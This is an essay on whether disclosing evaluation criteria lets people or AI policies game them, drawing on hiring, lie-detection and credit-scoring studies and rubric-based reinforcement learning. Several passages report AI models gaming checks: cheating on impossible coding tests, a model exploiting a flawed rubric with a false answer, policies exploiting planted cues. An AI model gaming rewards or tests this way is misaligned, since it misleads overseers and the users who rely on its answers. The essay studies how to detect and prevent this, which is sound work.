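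*The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments that make the result more convincing. The researchers tried to help the informed liars by ending the article they read with a plain summary, which said that convincing stories often include complications and largely avoid the other two kinds of remark. In the first experiment, with 209 students, participants could also bring notes and spoke through an interpreter, which gave them time to think. The second had 221 students and used an interpreter for only half of them. Neither experiment found that informed liars included more complications or fewer of the other remarks. If disclosure usually removed a gap of 0.47, the three experiments together would probably have shown it.

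Many of the students hadn't absorbed what they read. Afterward, the researchers asked them whether truth tellers typically report more complications than liars. In the three experiments, only 66%, 72% and 67% of those who had read the article answered correctly. In the 2020 experiment, 47% of those who hadn't read it gave the right answer. Vrij and colleagues suspect that some liars understood the article but didn't believe it, since liars tend to think complications make a story sound suspicious. Others may have believed it and still found complications hard to invent on the spot.

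People game a disclosed criterion only if they understand it, believe that it counts and can fake it. The three experiments don't show which of these conditions was not met. They do show that a style cue can still work after people are told about it, at least when the explanation is an extract from an academic article and the liars get no practice.

GPT-4o did not have this difficulty when Kleinberg and colleagues told it about the detail rule. However, it received a more direct hint than the students did, and it was rewriting a finished story, while the students were talking to an interviewer.

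Plausibility, which the article didn't mention, was the strongest cue in both 2022 experiments. A coder rated each story from 1 to 7 on how likely it was that events had happened as described, which is close to a holistic judgment. Ratings were higher for stories with more complications and fewer common knowledge details, while the amount of detail made no difference. Reading the article did not make the liars more plausible, although in the 2020 experiment it slightly narrowed the gap in how much plausibility stories gained after the recording. These results give some support for holistic judgment, but the judges were coders in a deception laboratory working from transcripts. Ordinary raters may not do as well, since they were guided by the wrong cues in other studies.

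### Job applicants who know what counts

Employers also have to choose whether to tell candidates how they will be judged. Many use assessment centers, in which candidates spend a day on exercises such as presentations and group discussions while trained observers rate them on several qualities. In an international survey from 2009, 43% of assessment centers revealed these qualities to candidates, compared with 29% about a decade earlier.

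Telling candidates how they will be judged could make the ratings better or worse. Candidates who don't know what counts may hide a strength because they misread the task, and telling them would remove this source of error. But it might also lead them to put on behavior they would never show at work.

Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues tested this in *Transparency of Assessment Centers* (2016). They ran practice assessment centers for 194 employed people who would soon be applying for new jobs. Some received a list of the five qualities being assessed, with examples of good behavior, and a reminder before each exercise. The others received none of this. The two best candidates each day won cash prizes. The researchers also asked supervisors to rate each candidate's performance at work.

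The two groups received equally high ratings on average. When the criteria were hidden, the overall ratings correlated 0.24 with the supervisors' ratings of how well people did their job tasks, compared with 0.08 when the criteria were disclosed.

This result is only weak evidence for hiding the criteria. Supervisors' task ratings were available for 176 people, roughly 90 in each group. With groups of that size, a gap as large as the one between 0.24 and 0.08 would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if disclosure had no effect. Ingold and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.045), but their test treated five pairs of correlations, one pair for each quality, as separate observations. The same candidates supplied all five pairs, so the test probably overstates the certainty. Candidates also joined groups based on which weekends they were free rather than at random,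 although the groups were similar in age, mental ability and job performance.

It is also unclear how disclosure could have lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.08 without changing the average rating. Ingold and colleagues suggest that disclosure helped some candidates and made others anxious. If these effects were unrelated to ability, they would add noise to the ratings, but noise alone would have to triple the spread of the ratings to cause a drop that large.

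Hidden criteria may also test something useful. Candidates who are better at guessing what an assessment center measures tend to get better ratings, and in one earlier study they also did better at work. Once the researchers controlled for this skill, that study's ratings no longer predicted job performance. Telling everyone the criteria makes the skill less important, so the ratings could predict performance less well even if nobody games them. An employer may well want staff who can work out what a situation calls for, but a developer has less reason to reward a policy for guessing what its grader wants.

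The same study had a more reliable result about self-promotion, which candidates in both groups reported doing to the same extent. Candidates who promoted themselves more tended to be better at their jobs when the criteria were hidden (a correlation of 0.24) and worse when the criteria were disclosed (−0.20). The difference between these correlations is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). Ingold and colleagues think that candidates who knew the criteria tailored their self-promotion to them, so it no longer resembled how they normally behaved. Kuncel and colleagues knew of no case in which the relationship between a cue and an outcome had reversed. This one came close, although the negative correlation on its own was not statistically significant.

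### Saying it and doing it

Interviews give a different result. *Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 269 people who took part in a training day for job applicants. Interviewers asked everyone the same questions and scored the answers against a guide. One question asked what candidates would do as the new head of a department whose employees didn't trust them. Candidates earned the top mark for saying they would seek regular contact and encourage staff to talk about their work, and the lowest for saying they would do nothing. Before each question, the interviewer told some of the candidates which quality it was meant to test.

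Candidates who were told the criteria scored higher on planning, leadership and cooperation. Averaged over the published results, their marks were about 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who had to guess. But the interviews predicted performance on simulated job tasks about equally well in both groups. Correlations between individual interview marks and task marks averaged 0.24 with hidden criteria and 0.22 with disclosed ones. Disclosing the criteria seems to have raised marks across the group without much changing how candidates ranked.

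Here too, people joined the groups according to when they were available. The group later told the criteria had scored higher on cooperation in the simulated tasks (3.26 against 3.06), which everyone completed before the interviews without knowing the criteria. Its higher interview marks may therefore be partly due to stronger participants.

*The Transparent Assessment Centre* (Kolk, Born and van der Flier, 2003), the largest hiring study, compared 297 job applicants in the Netherlands who received a handout with 393 who did not. The handout explained the qualities being assessed and gave examples of effective and ineffective behavior. Applicants who received it had a strong reason to use it, because a job depended on the outcome, but their average ratings were no higher. An earlier experiment with 149 students, randomly assigned to groups, found a small rise on only one of three qualities,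 sensitivity to others. Neither experiment followed people into their jobs, so neither can show whether disclosure made the ratings less accurate.

| Study | Who took part | Effect of disclosure on average scores | Correlation with performance, hidden and disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klehe and colleagues | 269 people in applicant training | higher | 0.24 and 0.22 (simulated tasks) |
| Ingold and colleagues | 194 people with jobs | none | 0.24 and 0.08 (supervisors' ratings) |
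| Kolk and colleagues | 690 job applicants | none | not measured |

The correlations in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, because one is an average over separate marks and the other uses overall ratings. Still, average scores are a poor test of whether disclosure does harm, because they rose in the study where the ratings kept their value and stayed the same in the study where the ratings may have lost it.

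Klehe and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why disclosure raises scores in interviews but seldom in assessment centers. An interviewee only has to describe good leadership, while a candidate in a group exercise has to lead people. Many outputs that raters judge are more like the interview. A model can earn credit for concern about safety by writing a sentence about it, as the models trained on medical rubrics did with disclaimers. A program that has to pass thorough hidden tests is more like the group exercise.

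In all three studies, disclosure also made ratings of the same quality more consistent across tasks. Among the Dutch applicants, the average correlation between ratings of the same or a similar quality in two different exercises rose from 0.22 to 0.31. In Ingold and colleagues' study, consistency rose while the ratings' correlation with job performance fell, so a developer who sees ratings become more consistent can't assume that the rubric has become more accurate.

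### Gaming an algorithm

In some countries, lenders use phone records to decide how much a person can borrow, and borrowers have learned which behaviors raise their limits. Björkegren and colleagues imitated this situation in an experiment in Kenya, with an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. They found that these records could predict things like income and intelligence test scores. An algorithm then judged people from these records, and the researchers could check its judgments against their own measurements.

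The researchers first measured how hard each behavior was to change by offering people money to change it, for example to make more calls in a given week. People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. Simple measures were also easier to change than complex ones. For example, a person can raise the average length of their calls more easily than change how much the length varies.

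They then built rules that took these differences into account. In their model, making a larger change becomes harder at an increasing rate. If a rule gives weight β to a behavior and changing the behavior by an amount d costs ½cd², the person's net gain is

gain = βd − ½cd²

This is largest when d = β/c, so people change a behavior more when it has a larger weight and is easier to change. The change adds β × d, or β²/c, to the person's score. Halving the weight therefore cuts the false part of the score to a quarter. As in Frankel and Kartik's model of websites, the harm comes from differences in how easily people can change their behavior. The new rules fit the original phone records less well than standard rules did, but worked better once people had responded.

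In the final stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10 at the time) if the app classified them as a particular type, such as a high earner. They varied how much people knew about the rule. According to a 2020 draft of the paper, disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by an average of 23%, compared with about 8% for rules designed to account for manipulation.

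This is clearer evidence that disclosure does harm than the hiring studies provide, perhaps because the settings differed. The participants learned about a rule that rewarded specific actions, such as sending more texts. These actions took no acting skill, and participants had time to carry them out. Liars in an interview had to turn an abstract idea like "complications" into a believable story while someone listened.

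Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from outside experiments, where more money is at stake. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who could receive certain benefits, they manipulated it on a scale equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another study, after a census included a question about owning a flat-screen television, people underreported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

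### Essays written for the scorer

Essay scoring offers an early example of people gaming an automatic judge of text. In 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, invited writing experts to trick its essay-scoring program, e-rater. The researchers explained in detail how the program worked, and the experts tried to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Trained human readers scored the same essays for comparison.

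The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. In the best-known case, the program gave a very high score to an essay that repeated a few paragraphs many times. Human readers immediately recognized the trick. The program rewarded features that usually accompany good writing, such as well-developed paragraphs, but could not detect the repetition. A rater who follows a short list of criteria literally would have the same weakness, unless the instructions allowed a veto.

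These experts had set out to fool the program, whereas most students who receive a rubric are trying to do good work. Reviews of research on rubrics generally find that students perform somewhat better when they use them. But if teachers mark the work with the same rubric, it is hard to tell whether a higher mark reflects better work or a closer match to the rubric. The education researcher Harry Torrance has used the phrase "criteria compliance" for cases in which meeting the criteria replaces learning. Students can do this without intending to deceive anyone, so they resemble a policy in training more closely than liars do.

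### One attempt or thousands

People often failed to exploit criteria they had just read about because they misunderstood them, doubted them or couldn't act on them in time. Training removes much of the protection these failures gave, because a policy can learn to exploit a criterion without understanding it or believing that it counts, as long as it occasionally displays the cue and receives a higher score when it does.

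Research suggests that coaching people on the criteria raises their ratings more than only describing the criteria does. Kolk and colleagues cite experiments on group discussions in which neither practice alone nor a short description of the criteria raised ratings, but training that combined a description, examples of good performance, and practice with feedback did. Klehe and colleagues found a similar pattern among police officers and firefighters seeking promotion. All of them could read what the interview would assess, but those who also attended a two-hour coaching session with role-play scored higher. They had chosen to attend, so they may already have been keener or better prepared.

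The liars in the experiments by Vrij and colleagues had one interview and never learned how any particular remark had affected the result, whereas reinforcement learning consists almost entirely of practice with feedback. If one in a thousand of the 320,000 scored answers in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training contained a trick that fooled the judge, the policy would receive about 320 undeserved rewards for it in a single pass, and each would make the trick more common. A policy also doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it has no reputation to lose.

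The failures of informed liars are therefore little reason to expect a style cue to stay reliable after training. The other two lie-detection methods are more relevant, because they succeeded by relying on evidence that the liar couldn't change. Practice doesn't help a liar produce a receipt for a trip that never happened, just as training doesn't help a policy make a false claim agree with a drug's leaflet.

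This protection depends on someone checking the evidence. In the second 2022 experiment, liars who had read about complications mentioned more checkable sources, such as photos or receipts, than liars who hadn't, although the article didn't cover such sources. Vrij and colleagues call this a poor choice, because an investigator could ask to see the photos. But the coders only counted the sources people mentioned, so the informed liars looked more honest by that measure. If raters counted an AI model's references without opening them, the model would receive the same credit, and training would teach it to add more.

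The Kenyan method may apply here too. Before choosing criteria, developers could measure how easily a policy can display each cue in a bad answer. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this with their planted cues. Developers would have to repeat the test as the policy improved, because training can make a difficult cue easy to display.

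## Hiding, changing or supplementing the criteria

Developers can try to keep a good rating rule working by hiding it from the policy, changing it before the policy learns to exploit it, or adding judgments that never affect the reward. The theory about hiding criteria concerns employers and workers. Nearly all the experiments on changing criteria use AI judges. The case for having raters apply a rule and then give an overall verdict comes mainly from settings where people judge other people.

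### When a secret rule beats a published one

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject an exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, turned this idea into a model. An employer needs two tasks done, and each worker finds one of them easier, but only the worker knows which. The employer values the work as

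benefit = (δ × smaller amount + larger amount) / (δ + 1)

where a higher δ means that neglecting one task does more harm.

Suppose a worker has ten hours, and a unit of work takes one hour on the easier task and 1.2 hours on the other. The worker can do 10 units of the easier task or about 4.5 units of each. With δ = 3, the first plan is worth 2.5 to the employer and the second 4.5. If the employer openly pays $5 a unit for both tasks, specializing earns $50 and balancing about $45, so the worker specializes. Now suppose the employer pays $10 a unit for only one task and tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which. Specializing earns either $100 or nothing, while balancing still earns about $45 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk may well choose to balance.

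Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay is a weighted sum of results on two tasks, no set of published rules can get workers who prefer different tasks to all do both. Secret weights can, but they expose workers to more risk, and the employer has to pay them more to accept it. Secrecy is most attractive when workers strongly dislike risk and only mildly prefer one task, and when the employer badly needs both tasks done. A published rule is better if workers hardly mind risk, if the employer already knows which task they prefer, or if extra work on one task largely makes up for neglecting the other.

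Dislike of risk is hard to apply to AI training, because standard reinforcement learning raises a policy's average reward. In the example, specializing has the higher average, $50 against $45. A policy would therefore respond to the coin toss much as it would to a fixed rubric that gave each task half the weight. If random criteria help in training, they probably help for some other reason.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or search, often don't need to be kept secret. People can game such an algorithm only if they can change the features it uses, know which changes will help, and gain enough from the decision to justify the changes. A short applicant for a job stocking shelves can't become taller after learning that height counts. A drug courier could look less suspicious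 by buying a plane ticket by card two weeks ahead, but would leave a data trail that a last-minute cash purchase avoids. When an algorithm combines many features, a person may have to change several of them together.

Few of these obstacles would stop a policy, which can change almost anything in its own text and can learn complicated combinations through reward. Cofone and Strandburg's case for disclosure is more relevant, because secrecy would prevent people from correcting the criteria. The short applicant who knows the rule can point out that someone has to fill the lower shelves too, and a pharmacist who could read the warfarin rubric might notice a missing line about small doses.

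### Policies that can read their rubrics

Most of the policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit the planted cues without being told about them. Hiding a rubric's text mainly prevents a model from using the criteria before it has been rewarded for meeting them, and some of that early use is beneficial.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) tested versions of a model from different points in training on about 4,000 questions, with or without criteria to keep in mind. A separate program checked the final answers. Accuracy was consistently higher with the criteria, and the gain did not shrink as the model improved. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) also reports better reasoning when Qwen3-8B had rubrics in its instructions. These gains appeared on questions with known answers, so they are unlikely to be just a better match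 to the rubric.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, used disclosure as a temporary aid in training. When their policy wrote several answers to a question, the first came with the most criteria in the instructions and the last with none. The share of criteria shown to answer i out of G was

share shown = (G − i) / (G − 1) × s

where s falls from near 1 to near 0 over the course of training. With eight answers and s at 0.5, the policy saw half of the rubric for the first answer, about 43% for the second and nothing for the eighth. The update then treated every answer as if the policy had written it without help, so the policy learned to give such answers without seeing the criteria. One model trained this way performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on 500 HealthBench questions. An AI judge scored the answers against written criteria, so this result doesn't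 rule out gaming.

Experiments with software tests, which resemble rubrics that a program can check, provide clearer evidence of harm. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) have tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the ordinary versions and stopped them from rewriting the tests, though they could still write code that handled only the tested cases. The experiment varied access to the tests but didn't train models on them, so it can't show whether hiding tests would work after a model had been trained on the test results.

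A model that can read a rubric can immediately exploit its errors. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that ask for a firm answer the evidence doesn't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents supplied contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave credit for answering "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug has no effect. Claude Opus read the rubric, gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no figure could be derived scored 36.

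Across 150 such questions, the attacking model beat or tied the honest answer with a false one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the rubrics. These rates are uncertain, because when Qin and colleagues rechecked one set of 45 answers with different AI checkers, the rate ranged from 33% to 76%. In 45 attempts, the attacking model never exploited rubrics based on a careful list of what the evidence allowed, but the checker used the same list to decide what counted as a violation, which favors those rubrics. Still, hiding the criteria would not have fixed the main fault in the ivermectin case, which was that a criterion was false.

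None of these studies trained otherwise identical policies with and without access to the rubric and compared how much they gamed it. A developer deciding whether to keep a rubric secret would need that comparison.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A rubric that changes during training might be harder for a policy to exploit than a fixed one. Yang and colleagues tested this with Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. It keeps at least three criteria and scores all 16 answers to a question on the same ones, so that their scores are comparable.

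On average, dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers the reward favors. It makes some advantages less steady than others. Suppose one answer leads the group average by 4 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. In general, if w is a criterion's weight, d is how far an answer is above or below the group on that criterion, and f is the chance of dropping it, then

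variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ w²d²

This comes to 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore produces a noisier signal than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate questions with different rubrics. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the largest model, as percentages.

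| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it reduced the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what mattered.

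The medical gains may also be due to chance, since Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The one setting they repeated, a medium-sized medical model with half the criteria dropped, scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

Dropping criteria one at a time is less effective when several of them reward the same statement. One medical rubric has three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise a policy can still earn credit for the same statement. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping them separately, but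 the largest gain came from the setting with two runs, and in the other pair of runs dropping them as a group scored lower.

A single-cue rule could change similarly, with a different cue for each comparison. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains models on an AI judge's preferences, draws one written principle at random for each comparison. This gave more robust results than using a single principle throughout. Human raters could do the same, and each judgment would stay simple. The developer would still need several good cues, because with poor ones, models would just game several cues instead of one.

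### Rewriting and repairing the rubric

Random selection can't add a criterion that nobody has written, and it can't help when every answer already meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a trained model whose eight answers all received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric no longer distinguished between them.

Some methods therefore add new criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues had an AI model compare the policy's current answers with those of a reference policy and turn the differences into criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a research assistant and updated its rubrics as it learned. They added criteria based on what it had found in its searches and favored those that still gave its answers different scores.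 Both methods can catch faults that appear only as the policy changes. But a fault isn't penalized until the AI model writing the criteria detects it, and by then the policy may have been rewarded for it many times.

Fan and Yoon show how vague wording makes criteria easier to game. One criterion required an answer to ask where the patient lived, because the schedule for checkups varies by region, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only said guidelines differ by region. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in about 70%.

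Their method, MetaRubric, rewrites such criteria between stages of training, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if scores then agree better with a panel of reference judges and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed. Without that review, a rubric revised to fit the policy's answers could drift toward rewarding whatever the policy already does.

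Training on the finished rubric from the start barely helped. On the harder part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 9.0 after training on the final rubric alone, and 13.0 after training on a rubric that changed along the way. Ordinary training on the original rubrics reached 10.6. Criteria that suit a model late in training may therefore work poorly early on. But another training algorithm reached 13.3 without revising the rubric, and each result comes from a single run, so the benefit of rewriting is also uncertain.

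Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one AI model write a bad answer that met every criterion. If a second model confirmed the fault, a third revised the rubric. They kept the revision only if it lowered the bad answer's score and a reviewer approved. They repeated this for up to seven rounds. Before revision, one rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

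Across nine tests, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for the originals, although the number of criteria barely grew. Asking a model to describe possible faults without writing the bad answers achieved only 71.7%. Qin and colleagues also found that adding general safety guidance to the instructions for writing rubrics did not close the gap. Concrete bad answers seem to reveal more than general warnings. The method still misses faults that the AI models don't recognize, and the rubric becomes a fixed target once training starts.

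People can use the same technique without software. For the warfarin rubric, a colleague might write an answer that warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol, recommends asking a pharmacist and says nothing about small doses of ibuprofen, but advises taking 10 grams of paracetamol a day. The answer would earn full marks even though that dose could cause liver failure.

### Penalties and proof

The obvious fix is to add a criterion that penalizes dangerous doses. Gunjal and colleagues recommend such negative criteria for frequent or high-risk errors. These criteria work best for faults that an expert can predict and describe precisely. Ryu and colleagues found that giving negative criteria more weight, or adding general ones against errors and padding, did little to stop answers from getting worse.

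It may be more useful to require evidence before giving credit. *OPD Before RL* describes answers that got high scores for including a statement that they were correct. The researchers told the judge to ignore such statements and quote the text that met each criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which covers models that also process images, a program checked every criterion it could, and the AI judge received only the information it needed to assess the rest. Both changes reduced the mistaken credit that a policy could exploit, without making scoring less accurate. Human raters could likewise highlight the sentence that earns each mark, which would make it harder to give credit for a general impression.

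### Audits that never enter training

A developer can check whether a rule is failing by asking other people for an overall verdict and keeping that verdict out of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both found their worst results this way, though with AI judges. In the second study, a judge from the same model family as the training judge also found a decline, but a smaller one. An auditor who shares the training judge's habits may therefore underestimate the damage. For human raters, this suggests choosing auditors who have never worked with the rule.

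Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had used holistic judgment to notice something that the measurements missed, but their judgment had no fixed role in the decision.

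Audits have weaknesses too. Auditors who are rushed non-experts, like the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, could miss the problem or even favor the worse model. An audit also becomes another training signal if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, though using new questions and auditors slows this down.

### A rule first, a verdict after

The same rater can also apply a rule and then give an overall verdict. Daniel Kahneman describes the best-known example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1950s he designed an interview for the Israeli army, whose interviewers had been forming general impressions that barely predicted how well recruits would do. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine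 the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score predicted it just as well as the sum.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) later adapted this for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Under their mediating assessments protocol, a group lists the key questions in advance, uses the facts to assess each one separately, and discusses the overall decision only when all the assessments are complete. The delay is meant to keep an early impression from influencing everything else.

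*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a 2024 study in which people judging AI outputs agreed substantially more when they had a yes-or-no checklist. Higher agreement doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate, and nobody seems to have tested whether an overall verdict remains useful once a model has been trained on the checklist. A team can record both the checklist results and the overall verdicts but train only on the checklist results. Answers that pass the checklist but get a poor overall verdict are then good candidates for an audit.

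### Help with checking claims

Checkable cues work only if raters can check them in the time they have. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant while they checked facts in AI outputs. The assistant made them more accurate, but they trusted it too much when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

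Arguments from AI models can also help if raters see both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two models argued opposite positions than after consulting a single model. In both studies, the outputs came from models that had not been trained on the assisted raters' judgments. With enough such training, a model might learn to write flawed answers that the assisting model doesn't flag. Search results are safer in this respect because the model being trained doesn't write them.

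### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about medicines and wants human raters to supply the reward. The following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines a checkable cue, a cutoff and a separate audit.

1. The rater opens the official leaflet for every drug named in the question or the answer, and copies out the lines that bear on the question.
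2. The rater counts the statements in the answer that contradict those lines, quoting the statement and the leaflet each time.
3. The cutoff is zero. An answer with any contradiction fails. An answer with none passes if it also gives the leaflet's main warning.
4. This result becomes the reward. The rater then gives an overall mark from 1 to 7, which the team stores but does not use in training.
5. Every week, two pharmacists who don't know the rule or its results read 200 answers that passed and 100 that failed. They take as long as they need and decide whether a patient could safely act on each one.

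Before training starts, the team should test the cutoff on answers that pharmacists have already judged. On the original warfarin question, answer A passes, but answer B fails because of its claim about small doses. The answer recommending 10 grams of paracetamol fails because the rater also opens the paracetamol leaflet.

The audits might produce these invented figures:

| | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 12 |
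|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass the rule | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Passing answers that pharmacists approve | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Failing answers that pharmacists approve | 30% | 32% | 60% |
| Estimated approval of all answers | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Between weeks 1 and 6, the pass rate and the estimated approval of all answers both rise, so the policy is improving. By week 12 the pass rate has risen again, but approval has fallen. Passing answers are now only 10 points more likely to be approved than failing ones, compared with 60 points at the start. The cue now barely predicts approval, although the developer's reward is at its highest. A high pass rate alone would not prove that the cue had failed, because a policy that had learned to give safe advice would also pass nearly every time.

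Small changes are harder to detect. With 200 passing answers in each audit, a fall in approval from 88% to 78% would be distinguishable from chance only about three times in four. To detect smaller declines, a team has to audit more answers or combine results from several weeks.

The team also needs to know whether the fault lies with the rule or the raters. Raters who are short of time may stop opening the leaflet. To check, the team can slip in answers with known contradictions. If raters miss them, they need more time or better tools. If raters catch them and the pharmacists still reject many passing answers, the policy's answers have developed a fault that the rule doesn't cover. For example, they may no longer include a question about whether the headache began after a blow to the head, which can mean bleeding in the brain for someone on warfarin.

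In that case the team should stop training, return to the version from week 6, and read the rejected answers to find what they have in common. It can then add a step to the rule and test the revised rule on new questions, with pharmacists who haven't seen the earlier answers.
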